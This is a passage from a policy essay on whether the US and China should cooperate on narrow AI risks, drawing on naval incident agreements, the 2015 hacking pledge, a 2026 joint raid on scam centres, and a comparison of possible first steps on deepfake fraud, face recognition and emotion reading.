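Washington and Beijing signed a looser agreement in 1998, which set up meetings about safety at sea but contained few rules of conduct. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. Regular meetings without clear rules seem to have worked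 less well than the Soviet agreement.

### The 2015 promise on hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its country's companies. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, tracked 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them against American organisations.

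The counts below come from FireEye data reported in Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* and The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*.

| Date | Active intrusions by the tracked groups |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 60 |
| Early 2015 | Just over 30 |
| Around the agreement, September 2015 | About 24 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 10 |

Roughly 70% of the fall in Chinese hacking came before the two presidents made any promises. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014 and attributes it to Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers. FireEye saw only what its customers and investigations revealed, so some of the decline may be due to hackers becoming harder to catch.

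Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking by 2018. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have made the promise while it moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilled intelligence officers. Alternatively, it may have kept the promise until trade disputes left it with little to gain. If the first explanation is right, a partner acting in bad faith would also have kept the promise for a while, so American officials should have learned almost nothing from the lull in 2016. Beijing, for its part, had called American complaints hypocritical after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US spying.

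It is unclear when China broke the promise. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a US intelligence official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though attacks had fallen "dramatically", according to the South China Morning Post. The next month American prosecutors charged more hackers and declared that China had violated the commitment (U.S. Department of Justice, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Earlier that year CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, had found little evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement's terms.

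The problem with the Obama-Xi agreement on spying was its vague terms. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, points out that neither president said where commercial spying ends and national security spying begins. A hacker who steals the design of a navigation system could be doing either. Neither side learns much from a promise if nobody can tell whether it was kept.

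Even so, China made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia, and two months after the summit the G20 leaders adopted almost the same sentence. Senior US and Chinese officials also began talks on cybercrime, but these lapsed after a few meetings. There is little sign that the agreement made either government trust the other more on other issues.

### Raids on scam centres

Police work against fraud is the closest existing parallel to cooperation on deepfakes. In April 2026 the FBI, Dubai's police and China's Ministry of Public Security announced the results of a joint operation against cryptocurrency scams. It closed at least nine scam centres and led to at least 276 arrests, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). The scammers befriended or courted people online, then persuaded them to put money into fake investments.

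Dubai's police led the raids and arrested 275 people, including three charged in San Diego. Thai police arrested one more, and Meta supplied information. The American announcement names the Chinese ministry as a partner but does not describe what it did. The court papers it describes concern romance, friendship and false investments, with no mention of cloned faces or voices. Zhou's *US and China in 'unprecedented' cooperation against scam centres in Dubai* notes that this rare cooperation came shortly before President Trump's visit to China, when both governments wanted good news.

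Cooperation continued after the visit. By July, according to Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026), the two countries had also worked together on drug smuggling, and the United States had handed over two suspects and China one. In September they announced a case involving ingredients for synthetic cannabinoids, reported in China Daily's *FBI, Chinese police bust synthetic drug traffickers* (2026). The work on drugs began before the work on fraud, so these cases don't show cooperation spreading from fraud to drugs. The two governments had restarted their work on narcotics by early 2024, and Chinese action on fentanyl ingredients was part of the trade truce of October 2025. A better relationship between the presidents could explain all of this cooperation.

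The Dubai operation was also small. By comparison, China's cooperation with neighbours such as Cambodia, Laos and Thailand led to the arrest and return of more than 20,000 fraud suspects to China in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (2026). Americans lost more than $12 billion to online scams in 2025, according to *US, Britain to coordinate on scam center takedowns* (Greig, 2026). The same article reports that the US and Britain, which are closer partners, committed in writing to parallel investigations, shared information and discussions about which country should prosecute. The announcements of the Dubai operation contain no such commitments. They report arrests, which do not show whether scams became rarer or whether either police force now trusts the other more.

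American investigators have a particular reason to be cautious about sharing tips with Chinese officials. US prosecutors allege that the Prince Group, which ran large scam centres in Cambodia, bribed officials of China's police and state security ministries for protection and warnings of raids, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The FBI's co-deputy director, Andrew Bailey, sees a clear link between Chinese criminal groups and the centres but no evidence that the Chinese government directs them, according to China National News' *“Chinese criminal enterprises” linked to “scam compounds throughout Southeast Asia and beyond”*. Even if the Chinese government is sincere about cooperating, a corrupt official could pass a tip to the criminals.

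### The case against talking

Sceptics can accept all of these cases and still argue that the next talks would do more harm than good. One fear is that a rival will talk to gain time. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* observes that safety talks look like a delaying tactic to a country that thinks it is falling behind. Chinese officials may suspect Washington of trying to slow them down while it restricts their supply of chips. American sceptics suspect Beijing of using the talks to get those chips. According to the institute, the two governments are also discussing different problems, since the American side worries about catastrophic misuse and the Chinese side about closing the gap in capability.

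Talks can also reveal technical knowledge. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property, and doubted that China was a trustworthy partner. A New Paradigms Forum essay argues that China built its nuclear industry in considerable part by systematically acquiring foreign technology, some of it through legal trade. Some safety research also improves performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the model both safer and more useful.

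Either side can also easily stop cooperating. When Beijing suspended military talks over Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, it also suspended cooperation on cross-border crime, narcotics, legal assistance and climate. None of these had anything to do with Taiwan, but cooperating on them had given Beijing something to withdraw.

The United States also made a concession to restart counternarcotics cooperation with China. In 2020 it had placed trade restrictions on a forensic institute of China's police ministry because of abuses against Uyghurs. Beijing complained that the restrictions hindered work on narcotics, and Washington lifted them in November 2023, when the two presidents agreed to resume that work. The United States gained help against fentanyl, which was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Human-rights advocates could fairly object that the deal sacrificed Uyghurs' interests.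 Any deal on biometric fraud would involve the same ministry.

Easy subjects may also crowd out urgent ones. Few officials in either government understand both AI and the other country, and time they spend on voice-cloning statistics leaves less for models that can attack a power grid. Leaders like agreements they can announce, and a modest success on fraud could give them an excuse to avoid the more urgent risks.

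### What the defenders answer

Cooperation on narrow risks may not build trust, but Hass and Chan argue that it can be useful without broad trust. Soviet captains stopped harassing a search because the procedure was clear and neither navy wanted a collision. Similarly, a warning about a cloned voice is useful if it stops a second theft, even if the officials involved distrust each other. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy considers verification far harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, but verification matters less for fraud warnings because the recipient can check them itself.

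Defenders of cooperation can address the risk of leaks by choosing topics carefully. RAND considers incident reporting and risk management methods safer to discuss than technical work. Singer would keep American methods for extracting sensitive data from models out of the talks, ask AI companies beforehand what might reveal their secrets, and reject any exchange of chips for safety promises. Fear of delay is a weak objection to cooperation on fraud, because exchanging warnings about scams does not slow either country's AI development.

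The risk that governments will suspend cooperation is harder to address. Moving the work outside government helps to some extent. China Focus contrasts climate cooperation, which depended on leaders and shrank when they lost interest, with the privately funded Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue on AI, which continued through a pandemic, a trade war and a crisis over Taiwan. But experts cannot freeze a bank transfer or call off a military response, and the limited government involvement that helps a dialogue survive may also limit its effect on policy.

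Defenders can argue that cooperation on narrow risks would not crowd out talks about dangerous models, because fraud investigators and the engineers who test face scanners are not the people who would negotiate those talks. This argument holds for routine exchanges but not for summits, where the presidents have only a few hours. The two governments could therefore keep fraud off the leaders' agenda and let police and standards bodies handle it.

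### Which subject to start with

Deepfakes, facial recognition and affect recognition each raise some issues on which cooperation is easy and others on which it is hard, so it makes more sense to compare specific steps than whole technologies. The ratings below are judgements based on how the two countries use and regulate each technology.

| Possible first step | Sensitivity | Ease of checking | Benefit to each side |
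|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about deepfake fraud | Low, if they leave out names and account details | Fairly easy: banks and officials can confirm a call | High for both |
| A pledge not to fake each other's leaders or commanders | Medium | Easy to spot a fake, hard to prove who made it | High for both in a crisis |
| Tests of face checks against masks and injected video | Low to medium: new attack methods need care | Easy: laboratories can repeat the test | High for both, since banks in both countries rely on such checks |
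| Limits on police face searches | Very high | Hard: outsiders cannot see watchlists | High for the people searched; both police forces would lose a tool |
| Findings on emotional dependence on chatbots | Low | Moderate: companies hold much of the data | Moderate for both, mainly for children |
| Limits on police emotion reading | High | Very hard: police could use it in secret | High for suspects; police lose little if the software does not work |

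Fraud warnings and tests of face checks are the best subjects for cooperation. An American laboratory can repeat a Chinese test result without having to trust anyone in China. It can't do this with a warning, but warnings would save money sooner. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a safe subject, but researchers could share most of their findings by publishing them, so officials would have less reason to talk to each other.

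The steps that would reveal the most about intentions are less convenient. A government planning to deceive the other in a crisis would not want to give up fakes of military commanders, so keeping that pledge would be evidence of restraint, if investigators could tell who had made a fake. Both governments would give up much more by limiting police face searches. Abandoning emotion-reading software may not be a similar sacrifice, because a police force that had already found the software useless would lose nothing by promising to stop using it.
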